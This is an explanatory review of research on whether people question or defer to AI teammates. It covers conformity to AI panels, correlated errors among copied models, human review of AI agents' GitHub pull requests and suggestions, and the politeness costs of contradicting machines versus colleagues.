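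Salomons and colleagues therefore chose a task without an obvious answer. Participants picked which of six drawings best matched a word such as "irony". In six of the 20 rounds, three toy robots all picked the same drawing, which was different from the participant's, and the participant could then change their choice. The 15 people who saw the robots' picks switched to match them 29% of the time, compared with 6% for 15 people who didn't see them. Many of those who saw the picks stopped switching after the robots picked a wrong answer, much as people stopped using Dietvorst and colleagues' statistical model after seeing it err.

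A robot may put more pressure on people when the group also includes humans. *Adults still can't resist* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) found normative conformity in Asch's task when only one member of the group was a robot.

The most direct comparison of human and AI teammates is a doctoral thesis. *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (Zhong, 2024) found that humans and AIs had about the same informational influence, but that normative influence was stronger in human teams. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that people playing a cooperation game reported slightly less pressure to conform when one of their teammates was labeled as an AI. If this pattern holds generally, people who are sure of their answer should contradict an AI majority more readily than a human one, while people who are unsure should defer to both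 about equally.

### When every AI on the panel agrees

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested what happens when people are unsure by having 348 people in Japan make 50 yes-or-no predictions each. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and participants' first predictions 64% of the time.

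The table shows how often people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one when most of the AIs were wrong. Such a switch counts as overreliance even under the stricter rule that Schemmer and colleagues proposed.

| Prediction | All three AIs wrong | Two of three wrong | All five AIs wrong | Four of five wrong | Three of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 80% | 49% | 32% |
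| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 42% | 50% | 16% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 56% | 38% | 33% |

With three AIs, one dissenter roughly halved overreliance in every task. With five, the overreliance figures are too noisy to show one dissenter's effect, because unanimous panels were usually right and so made few mistakes to measure. One dissenter among five did reduce how often people switched to the majority's answer overall, from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task.

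But dissent also made people reject good advice. When participants started with the wrong answer and most of a three-AI panel had the right one, they corrected themselves 90% of the time on questions about income if the panel was unanimous, and 46% if it was split. The share fell from 54% to 31% for reoffending and from 59% to 37% for dating. Dissent mainly made people more willing to reject the majority's advice, and didn't make them noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong. When people had initially disagreed with the majority, their final answers were no more accurate after a split verdict than after a unanimous one.

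Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't script the AIs' disagreement. The AIs were decision trees (simple models that sort cases through a series of questions) that agreed on some cases and disagreed on others, so the cases themselves may explain part of the difference.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) controlled whether an AI dissented. In a text chat, one AI tried to persuade people to eat more healthily while a second AI took part as a fellow listener. People's attitudes changed more when the second AI was persuaded, and less when it resisted. This supports the view that a dissenting AI helps people resist persuasion, although the advice in this study was sensible.

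The size of the panel made less difference than how much its AIs agreed. Three AIs gave slightly better final accuracy than one on the income task (about 74% against 71%) and the dating task, but five gave no clear improvement over one on any task. Larger panels also didn't consistently make people rely on AI more.

Some participants described social pressure. One wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." But average ratings of pressure stayed below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, so most people probably followed the panel because they thought it was right. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on how much people relied on them. But the experiment had no human panel, so it can't show whether people would have resisted three human colleagues who were wrong more or less often.

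### More speakers, same arguments

Adding AIs to a discussion can change people's minds even when the AIs add no new arguments. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had about 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AIs. The AIs agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. The three versions differed only in the number of AIs, which gave the same arguments in the same order.

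When three AIs disagreed with participants, the participants' opinions moved an average of 0.51 points towards the AIs' position on a six-point scale. When one AI disagreed, their opinions moved an average of 0.16 points away from its position. Five AIs were no more persuasive than three, and more participants in the five-AI group rejected the arguments and moved further from the AIs' position. Participants facing several AIs also reported more pressure to agree than those facing one.

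Three AIs changed people's opinions more than one AI did on video games, but not on self-driving cars. Neither question has a right answer, so people who changed their opinions weren't failing to catch an error.

A lone AI dissenter might gain influence over time. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026), people stated their opinions five times while talking with several AIs. A united AI majority changed opinions fastest on tasks that depended on information. A persistent AI minority had less influence at first but sometimes produced slower, deeper changes, which fits Nemeth's argument that dissent makes people reconsider their views.

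### Three advisers, or one adviser three times?

Agreement among advisers is good evidence that they are right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³). They therefore agree on 37% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 93% of the time.

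Now suppose the three advisers are copies of one AI and always give the same answer. They are right 70% of the time, the same as one copy, so their agreement adds no information.

This makes a large difference to somebody who disagrees with them. Take a person who is right 64% of the time, like the average participant in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, and whose errors are independent of the advisers'. If a unanimous panel contradicts this person, the odds that the panel is right are

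(0.7 / 0.3)^*k* ÷ (0.64 / 0.36),

where *k* is the number of independent advisers.

| | Three independent advisers | Three identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| How often all three agree | 37% | 100% |
| How often they are right when they agree | 93% | 70% |
| Chance they are right when this person disagrees | 88% | 57% |

Three independent advisers look the same on the screen as three copies of one adviser. The person should nearly always defer to the independent advisers. With the copies, the choice is nearly even, so any further reason to doubt their advice should be enough to decide against deferring.

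Real AIs usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Two copies of a language model can word their answers differently or even reach different conclusions, because they generate text with some randomness. But they learned from the same data and are likely to share blind spots. Song and colleagues point out that anyone can easily set up many agents based on the same source, so the number of agents holding an opinion is unrelated to its accuracy.

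Tsuchiya and Baba chose decision trees that differed from one another, so a unanimous verdict in their experiment was better evidence than agreement among three copies of one chatbot. If people defer as much to copies, they will be making a worse mistake than the participants did. Suppose ALEX-3 drafts a budget and two other agents that run on the same model approve it. The manager sees three approvals, but if the model tends to overlook duplicate charges, all three agents may have missed a conference that was charged twice.

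### When the AIs can outvote you

If AI teammates have votes, a majority of them can overrule a person as well as influence them. Hu and colleagues (2025) had people design bridges with two AI teammates, each with an equal vote. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025), 175 engineering students took part. In each of 30 trials, the student and the AIs, called Alex and Taylor, all proposed a next step and then voted on the proposals. The majority won, and the team then saw whether the decision had helped the bridge.

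Students who lost a vote didn't react very negatively if the outcome was good, but changes in their self-confidence didn't consistently match whether the team's choice had been better or worse than their own. That could make it hard for them to learn when to stick with their own choice. Even one AI that was often wrong significantly worsened the team's performance. No students worked with human teammates, so the experiment can't show whether losing to two people would have felt different.

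Correlated errors also reduce the value of the human vote. On a yes-or-no question, the human decides only when the two AIs disagree. If each AI is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of questions. If they are identical copies, they never disagree, so the human's objections never change the decision.

The power to punish may affect people more than formal authority alone. Zhong found that giving an adviser formal authority had no significant effect on people's decisions, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. But people made worse decisions when an authority figure could choose to punish them, and an AI with this power influenced them about as much as a human did.

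### What share of the group is AI?

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of AIs in groups of 24. For 40 rounds, members described the same abstract shape in one sentence, each time with a new random partner. They earned more when their description was similar to their partner's. The humans knew that some partners might be AIs, but not which ones or how many.

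| AIs in the group | Humans in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

Groups with a few AIs or a large majority of AIs agreed about as well as the all-human group, or slightly better, while the groups in between agreed less. The final descriptions contained words like "rabbit" and "sit" when there were three AIs, and words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" when there were 18.

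The AIs had an advantage because their descriptions were more alike than the humans' before anyone had interacted. They also changed their wording less from round to round. In groups where at least a third of the members were AIs, the humans moved towards the AIs' way of describing the shape more than the AIs moved towards the humans'.

People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In the group with 18 AIs, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed. Yet people in that group agreed less with the description they settled on than people in the group with three AIs did.

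That isn't quite a failure to challenge, because Chen and colleagues paid people to match their partners. When most partners are AIs, people earn money by sounding like an AI. The study also seems to have had only one group for each share of AIs, and the last had just six humans. The differences could partly reflect the particular people in each group, so the exact share at which AIs take over is uncertain.

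### Several people checking one AI

In theory, a second checker should help a lot. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events the aid failed to announce. If two people watched independently and each missed 41%, both would miss only 17% (0.41²) of these events.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional airline pilots and again found that a second crew member didn't reduce these errors. The second person evidently didn't act as an independent check, perhaps because both people relied on the aid or because each assumed that the other was watching the gauges.

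Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that groups could rely on an AI more than individuals did, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants worked alone or in a group to judge the risk that defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI. When groups overturned a wrong recommendation, they were more confident about it than individuals were. Groups often began by discussing the AI's recommendation, which could have anchored the rest of the discussion.

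Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite. Groups were less likely than students working alone to abandon a right answer for a chatbot's wrong one. The study gave master's students 19 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated chatbot that got 13 right and six wrong. The chatbot's first nine answers were all correct, so the students had reason to trust it by the time it made a mistake. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and the rest worked in groups of four.

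Some groups saw the chatbot's advice before they discussed the puzzle, and the others saw it afterwards. Groups that talked first followed wrong advice less often but also rejected more of the correct advice. They finished with 75% of the puzzles right, against 79% for groups that saw the advice first and 69% for students working alone. Groups that talked first had started from a lower level and had only one minute to consider the advice, so the small gap between the two kinds of group is weak evidence about which order works better.

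The experiment was very small. Natali and colleagues report six groups, although their error counts and averages are consistent with seven. Even seven groups would have received only 42 wrong answers from the chatbot in total.

The type of task might explain why groups helped in one experiment and not in the other. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove in a discussion that a defendant won't reoffend. A member who doubts the AI therefore has little to persuade the group with. This can't be the whole explanation, because the cockpit crews could have settled any doubt by looking at a gauge. A second person also has to check the evidence themselves before they can use it to persuade anyone.

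Group size may also affect trust in an AI, though the evidence is indirect. *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes two experiments by Georganta and Ulfert in which a trained participant played the "AI". People in teams of two trusted a human teammate more than the supposed AI, but the experiment with teams of three found no difference. The experiments used separate samples and measured trust, so they don't show whether adding a third person changed how often anyone challenged the AI.

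None of the studies in which several people checked one AI compared it with a human who made the same mistakes, so we can't tell from them whether groups challenge an AI less. Two managers might overlook the duplicate conference in Alex's budget as easily as in ALEX-3's, especially if each signs assuming the other has checked the travel line.

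## How much are AI agents questioned in software code review?

On GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, people review AI agents' code about as often as human colleagues' code, but they write fewer comments and ask fewer questions about the agents' code. When an AI reviews code, people reject most of its suggestions, usually without replying.

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. Other contributors can read the changed lines, comment on them, ask for changes or approve. For example, if the change lets an online shop accept discount codes, a reviewer might ask what happens when the basket is empty. The project's maintainers accept a pull request by merging it, which adds the code to the project. GitHub records who took each step and when, and open-source projects leave that record public. AI agents now open and review pull requests from their own accounts,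 so this is probably the largest record of people and AI agents working side by side. AIDev, a dataset that several of the studies below use, covers more than 932,000 pull requests.

### When an AI writes the code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both. The rates per pull request in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

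| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any human review | 2,896 (30%) | 1,718 (31%) |
| Human review comments | 4,164 | 4,128 |
| Review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Human commands to an AI agent | 1,647 | 72 |
| Review comments and commands per pull request | 0.60 | 0.75 |

People were as likely to get involved with the AI's work as with human colleagues' work, but they left about 40% fewer review comments on it. Of all their comments on the AI's work, 26% were commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, which Duma and colleagues count separately from review. Some of these commands are challenges, such as telling an agent to fix its code, but others, such as telling it to rerun the tests, are not. If every command counts as a challenge, the gap shrinks to about 20%.

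Authors' replies may explain some of what remains. The review comments include remarks like "done" and "thanks", which authors often write back to reviewers. Such a reply would count as a human comment only if the author were human.

Human reviewers of AI code were also more likely to share the review with an AI agent. Among pull requests that received any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. AI agents alone reviewed more than half of each kind.

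### Fewer comments, longer conversations

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They studied 278,790 conversations in 300 projects, each a chain of comments on one block of changed code. Conversations that a human reviewer started were 11.8% longer when an AI had written the code.

Both results can be true, because Duma and colleagues counted comments across whole pull requests, including those that nobody commented on, while Zhong and colleagues measured the length of each conversation. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 1.97 for AI-written code. If reviewers started ten conversations about a colleague's code and six about an AI's, the colleague's code would get about 18 comments and the AI's about 12, even though the conversations about the AI's code were longer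 on average.

Reviewers didn't necessarily have more to say in the longer conversations, either, because Zhong and colleagues' count includes replies from the code's author. The AI replied in about two thirds of the conversations about its code, so it wrote at least 0.66 of the 1.97 comments per conversation, leaving at most 1.31 from people. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't, and the reviewer complained about the offer rather than the code.

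Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human code led to a related change in the code, against 17.5% for AI code. The real gap may be much smaller, because the 17.5% seems to count changes only from conversations that ended before the AI replied. About a third of conversations about AI code ended that way, so roughly half of those led to a change, much like the conversations about human code. The measure also misses the strongest challenge, outright rejection of a pull request, which it counts as "no change".

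The clearest difference is in what reviewers wrote. About 43% of their comments on human code asked a question, compared with 23% on AI code (summed from Zhong and colleagues' categories). Comments that made a suggestion without asking anything or pointing out a weakness made up 12% of those on human code and 33% of those on AI code. Where reviewers would ask a colleague why they did something, they apparently tell an agent what to do. Reviewers therefore question AI agents about half as often as they question people, but correcting an agent without asking it anything is still a challenge.

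### Do reviewers relax over time?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. A reviewer on GitHub can approve, request changes or only comment. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

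Yu and colleagues think reviewers became less careful out of habit and under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it just as closely, and so would not write fewer comments. But the number of comments doesn't measure how closely reviewers read, because careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code got better. All of the agents were updated during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

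There is some evidence against the explanation that the agents improved. Approval rose more with the number of AI pull requests a person had reviewed than with the date, whereas improvements to the agents should show up by date. The two are hard to separate, though, because reviewers gain experience as time passes. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But that fall could also have happened because developers began giving routine changes to agents, which left people with the harder ones.

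By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of merged AI pull requests became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of merged AI pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had dropped to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests.

Agarwal and colleagues say this conflicts with Yu and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things at different times. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, about when the decline reported by Agarwal and colleagues begins. Also, more pull requests could get a review even as each review becomes lighter.

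The definition of "review" also makes a large difference. Agarwal and colleagues' figures imply that people reviewed about 86% of merged human-written pull requests, while Duma and colleagues found human review in 31% of the human-written ones they studied. One reason is that Duma and colleagues included pull requests that nobody merged. They also treated any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read the code carefully and approved it without commenting.

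### Why the counts can't settle the question

AI and human pull requests also differ in what they change, and Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or complexity of those changes. This matters because a spelling correction needs fewer comments than a new login system. Agarwal and colleagues note that studies have found conflicting results on whether AI agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's.

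An AI agent also usually has a person directing it. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of AI pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent, whereas 21.5% of human pull requests had no review more independent than that. AI code therefore gets more independent review than human code if this developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author. The developer might also have corrected the agent several times before the pull request existed, and GitHub would have no record of it.

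The "human" code includes some AI-written code, because people submit it from their own accounts. Zhong and colleagues counted this code as human even when the submitters disclosed the AI's help. This mixing probably makes the human and AI groups look more alike than they are.

Most importantly, none of these studies knows how many errors the code contained, so they can count challenges but can't calculate a catch rate.

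### The same code with a different label

Experiments that randomly vary how work is labelled avoid these problems, but their results for code review are mixed. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. Each piece had a short note stating the author's seniority and whether they had used AI, both of which the researchers assigned at random.

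The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.06. Engineers rated both the code and its author lower when the note described the author as junior rather than very senior, but this lower opinion again didn't lead them to leave more comments.

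The AI label in this experiment described a person who had used AI, not an agent working alone, so a human was still answerable for the code. Some engineers may also have missed the label, which would hide an effect. Three of the four pieces of code contained deliberate bugs, but Butler and colleagues report the number of comments rather than how many bugs the engineers found.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision labeled as either human or AI. The experiment distinguished correct revisions from incorrect ones. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

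Other studies have found that people are harder on AI. In an experiment that predates modern language models, Huang and colleagues showed 37 students code changes, and the students accepted fewer of the ones labeled as machine-written. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers as 9% less competent if they had used AI. That penalty came entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. Butler and colleagues found no penalty among the Microsoft engineers, possibly because 98% of them used AI to write code. None of these experiments found that reviewers go easier on code because an AI wrote it.

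### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests. About 65% initially trusted AI pull requests less than human ones, and 61% required more evidence before approving them. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 44% said they would block an AI's pull request until somebody resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a person's.

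The survey suggests that reviewers may challenge agents without leaving comments, by running the code and fixing faults themselves, which could explain why these answers seem to conflict with the lower comment counts. For AI pull requests, respondents gave higher priority to running the code themselves and lower priority to writing feedback. The share who would rewrite some of the logic to check it rose from 11% to 21%, while the share who would ask for clarification fell from 71% to 50%.

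Reviewers can also put off or skip an AI's pull request. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which reports other answers from the same survey, about 65% of respondents said a vague, generic description made them more likely to do so. Half said the same about very large pull requests that the submitter hadn't divided into clear parts. Reviewers may therefore have declined to read some of the AI pull requests that got no human review, rather than accepting them without question.

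The same survey asked whether respondents would accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52% would accept one from a human and 20% would accept one from an AI. Rahman and colleagues call the gap an upper bound, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

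Still, these are only reports of what people believe they do. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 blog posts and online discussions about code review. Some developers said they treated AI code like the work of an overconfident junior and read every line. Others said that polished code made reviewers less careful, or that they had too much AI code to do more than skim it. A team could contain both kinds of reviewer, and its average level of scrutiny would not show the difference.

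### When an AI reviews the code

Developers adopt code suggestions from AI reviewers much less often than those from human reviewers. Zhong and colleagues found that they adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. The gap was similar for suggestions about defects (17% against 54%), so it isn't only because AI reviewers comment on less important things.

AI reviewers also made far more suggestions than human reviewers, 88,011 compared with 25,673. So although developers adopted a smaller share of the AI suggestions, they adopted almost the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people.

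AI suggestions may be adopted less often because they are worse, so a low adoption rate doesn't show that developers are biased against AI. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The most common reason was that the suggestion was wrong (29%). In another 24% of cases the developer fixed the problem differently, and in 11% the developer reported fixing it but the researchers found no matching change. So in about a third of these cases, the developer seems to have accepted the AI's criticism without using its code.

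Most AI comments get no reply. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment, compared with about half of those between people. A developer who didn't reply may have agreed and made the change, or may have ignored the comment. Zhong and colleagues' figures suggest that developers more often ignored it. An AI's first comment on human code led to a related change, with no further discussion, in 24.5% of conversations. That is a little under 30% of the conversations that ended after the first comment, so about seven in ten unanswered comments led to no lasting change.

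Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. They checked whether somebody had clicked GitHub's resolve button on each of 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 projects.

| What happened to the AI's comment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody marked it resolved | 39,061 | 71% |
| Unresolved, with a reply | 1,056 | 2% |
| Unresolved, without a reply | 14,596 | 27% |

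Developers who resolve a comment without replying may not agree with it, because they can press the button to clear away a comment they don't intend to act on. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that resolution is an imperfect measure. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter test, which required a code change that addressed the comment and survived in the merged version. The projects and AI reviewers also differed, but the gap between 71% and 30% suggests that many "resolved" comments changed nothing. Developers probably ignored at least the 27% of comments that they neither resolved nor answered, although they may have acted on a few and forgotten to press the button.

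Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions under unresolved comments. Developers resisted the AI's comment in 260 of them (55%) and accepted it without marking it resolved in 114 (24%). Open argument was rare, with only 39 discussions categorized as "challenging agent feedback", but this report defines challenge much more broadly. It also includes discussions in which developers told the AI that the code was intentional (112), that the suggestion was wrong (67), that they had accepted the trade-off (19), that the code already contained the fix (12) or that the comment had little value (11).

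Knowing the project seems to help people contradict an AI. Cynthia and colleagues classed the most active fifth of each project's contributors as core developers. Core developers replied that the code was intentional in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for other contributors. The other contributors were more likely to say that the AI was wrong (19% against 11%), which they could often tell from the code itself.

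## Is it socially easier to contradict an AI than a colleague?

Contradicting an AI is probably easier socially than contradicting a colleague, since people are blunter with machines than with each other, but the evidence doesn't show that people challenge AIs more as a result. There is good reason to expect they would. People often keep quiet around colleagues, who might take offence, hold a grudge or write their performance reviews. An AI does none of these things, so a person who spots its mistake has little reason to keep quiet.

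### How often people keep quiet at work

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 34 of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of looking like a troublemaker or complainer. Others were afraid of damaging a relationship or thought that speaking up would change nothing. The 85% includes people who felt this way only once, so it doesn't show how often people with a concern stay silent.

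Amy Edmondson found that a team can look better than it is when its members keep quiet about mistakes. In 1996 she compared medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting the best-run teams to make fewer. They reported more, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. Her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that members asked for help and discussed errors more in teams with high psychological safety.

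In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew errors. In 31 of them (84%), a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, so the junior pilot was usually the one who needed to speak up. But the 84% includes pilots who never noticed the mistake as well as those who noticed and said nothing. It also leaves out flights where someone spoke up and prevented an accident.

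In a 2012 study, Bienefeld and Grote asked 1,751 airline crew members about speaking up. The crew members reported staying silent in about half of the situations where speaking up mattered for safety.

Pilots who do speak up may still back down. As an Air Florida jet took off from Washington in 1982, the first officer said several times that the instrument readings didn't look right. The captain told him they were fine, and the first officer answered that maybe they were. The plane hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

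Most of this research is about speaking up to a superior, so it is an imperfect baseline for AI teammates. The manager in the budget experiment outranks Alex, the human subordinate, and risks much less by correcting him than Alex would by correcting the manager. ALEX-3, the AI employee, is also a subordinate. Correcting an AI instead of a person should therefore spare this manager less social risk than the research on silence suggests.

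### What makes disagreement awkward

Linguists explain this awkwardness with the idea of face, a person's public self-image. Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026) attribute the idea to the sociologist Erving Goffman in *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, and note that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on it. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of. Negative face is the wish to act without interference from others. Telling Alex that he counted a conference twice threatens his positive face, and asking him to redo the budget by noon threatens his negative face.

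*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives a simple example of the choice this creates. Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is. She can tell him that France has no king, which points out his mistake, or she can make up an age, which spares his feelings but leaves him believing in the king. A manager who notices the double charge and signs Alex's budget anyway does much the same as Mary when she makes up an age.

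Brown and Levinson summarised how threatening a remark is with a rough formula:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*.

*D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is how much of an imposition that kind of remark is in their culture. As *W* rises, people soften the remark more, and when *W* is high enough, they don't make it at all. The first officer's "maybe" is an example of softening when *P* is high.

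The formula assumes that the listener has a face to threaten. If an AI has none, *W* should be zero however large the other terms are, and people can be expected to contradict it without softening what they say.

### People are blunter with machines

People soften their words less with machines. In *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots*, Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues (2023) had a robot or a human ask 40 people awkward questions designed to draw out a "no". Participants used more indirect politeness when they disappointed the human.

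People are still polite to machines, however. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people use face-saving moves even with robots. Both descriptions can be right if people are polite to robots, but less so than to humans.

Coelho and colleagues found a similar mixture when 13 German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either a human partner or a robot arm that researchers secretly controlled. People gave the robot more direct commands, such as "let go", but also made more conventionally polite requests, such as "Can you give it to me?" With a human partner, they asked for information more often and softened their requests in subtler ways. The experiment was tiny and studied requests rather than disagreements.

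*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers far more people. It draws on 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from two weeks in spring 2026. An AI model classified the user's tone in each conversation.

| Tone | Share of conversations | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 81.5% | Terse commands, with no softening or acknowledgment |
| Neutral | 11.6% | Matter-of-fact |
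| Polite | 5.6% | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation |
| Rude | 0.9% | Hostile, dismissive or demeaning |
| Deferential | 0.4% | Excessively apologetic or hedged |

Few people would talk to a colleague this way all day, but Shao et al. had no conversations between colleagues for comparison. The users were also alone with a chatbot they had opened themselves, so they may have been treating it like a search box. People might be more courteous to an AI with a name and a place on the organisation chart.

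The evidence on how much pressure people feel is weaker. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, the 236 people playing the cooperation game reported slightly less pressure to conform when the researchers had labelled one teammate as an AI (p = 0.031).

That was the only clear difference among the survey's questions about trust, fairness, group cohesion and pressure, so it could easily be due to chance. The label had no detectable effect on how much people contributed to the shared pot. The question was also about the whole group, which included two other humans, so the answers are little evidence of pressure from the AI itself.

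### Telling an AI what is wrong with a meeting

People may also find it easier to give criticism to an AI, though the evidence for this is thin. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a "virtual co-host" in video meetings where students ranked items for surviving at sea. The co-host was a simple program that privately messaged quieter members to ask whether they felt able to contradict others and whether anyone's behaviour was holding them back. It also offered to pass anonymous feedback to the human host.

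One participant said they would probably be more honest with the AI co-host "because it's an inanimate being". But only seven of the 17 people who received the questions answered all three, and of those seven, one wrote feedback for the host and six declined to give any. The questions were about the meeting, so even an honest answer wasn't a challenge to the AI.

The co-host also criticised people, who found its criticism easy to dismiss. It told some hosts that members hadn't felt comfortable expressing themselves, and told people who talked a lot to make room for others. One host, who had done 68.7% of the talking, said nobody had hogged the time. Another participant decided their own behaviour was fair to everyone, while a quieter member of the same meeting was frustrated with them.

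Houtti and colleagues conclude that AIs exert little social pressure. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the AI with a human co-host sending the same messages, and people are good at explaining away criticism from humans too. The researchers also triggered some of the messages themselves, whether or not anyone in the meeting had complained.

### The other people in the room

Contradicting an AI can still be socially awkward when other people are watching. In the video calls with Lisa, some people softened their objections because their human partner was listening. One participant told Johnson and colleagues that the AI doesn't care how people treat it, but that "human sociology" still affects how people behave towards it.

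Some participants also applied their usual manners to Lisa. One thought of it as a third coworker and followed "normal coworker norms". Another said Lisa's kindness made them less likely to ignore it, and they would have interrupted it more if it had been "a bit of a troll". A friendly persona may therefore bring back some of the social pressure that the AI was supposed to remove.

Agreeing with the AI could also be awkward. Lisa often sided with whoever had the stronger opinion, and one such person worried that their partner would feel outnumbered by "me and this AI thing". Out of consideration, they agreed more openly with their partner, regardless of whether Lisa was right.

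At work, a person is often responsible for an AI's output. In the code review records, a developer usually directed the AI agent's work, and somebody must have chosen to give ALEX-3 the budget. Pointing out the double charge in a meeting could embarrass that person. In such cases, *W* depends more on who is responsible for the AI than on the AI itself.

### Does a lower social cost lead to more challenge?

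Catching an error takes two steps, and politeness mainly affects the second:

catch rate = *n* × *s*,

where *n* is the share of errors that a person notices, and *s* is the share of those that they do something about. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a manager notices half of Alex's errors and raises 80% of those, for a catch rate of 40%. With ALEX-3 the manager is happy to raise every error, so *s* is 100%. If the manager reads ALEX-3's work less closely and notices only 35% of its errors, the catch rate falls to 35%, even though contradicting ALEX-3 costs nothing.

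The experiment by Wiles and colleagues suggests that noticing an error is often harder than pointing it out. Managers flagged errors in documents without having to face whoever, or whatever, had written them, so politeness can't explain the errors they missed. Those who read about the AI tool still missed more than half, and the others did about equally well. Noticing a duplicate charge takes time and some knowledge of which conferences the team attended. A manager who lacks these will miss it, however comfortable they are contradicting an AI.

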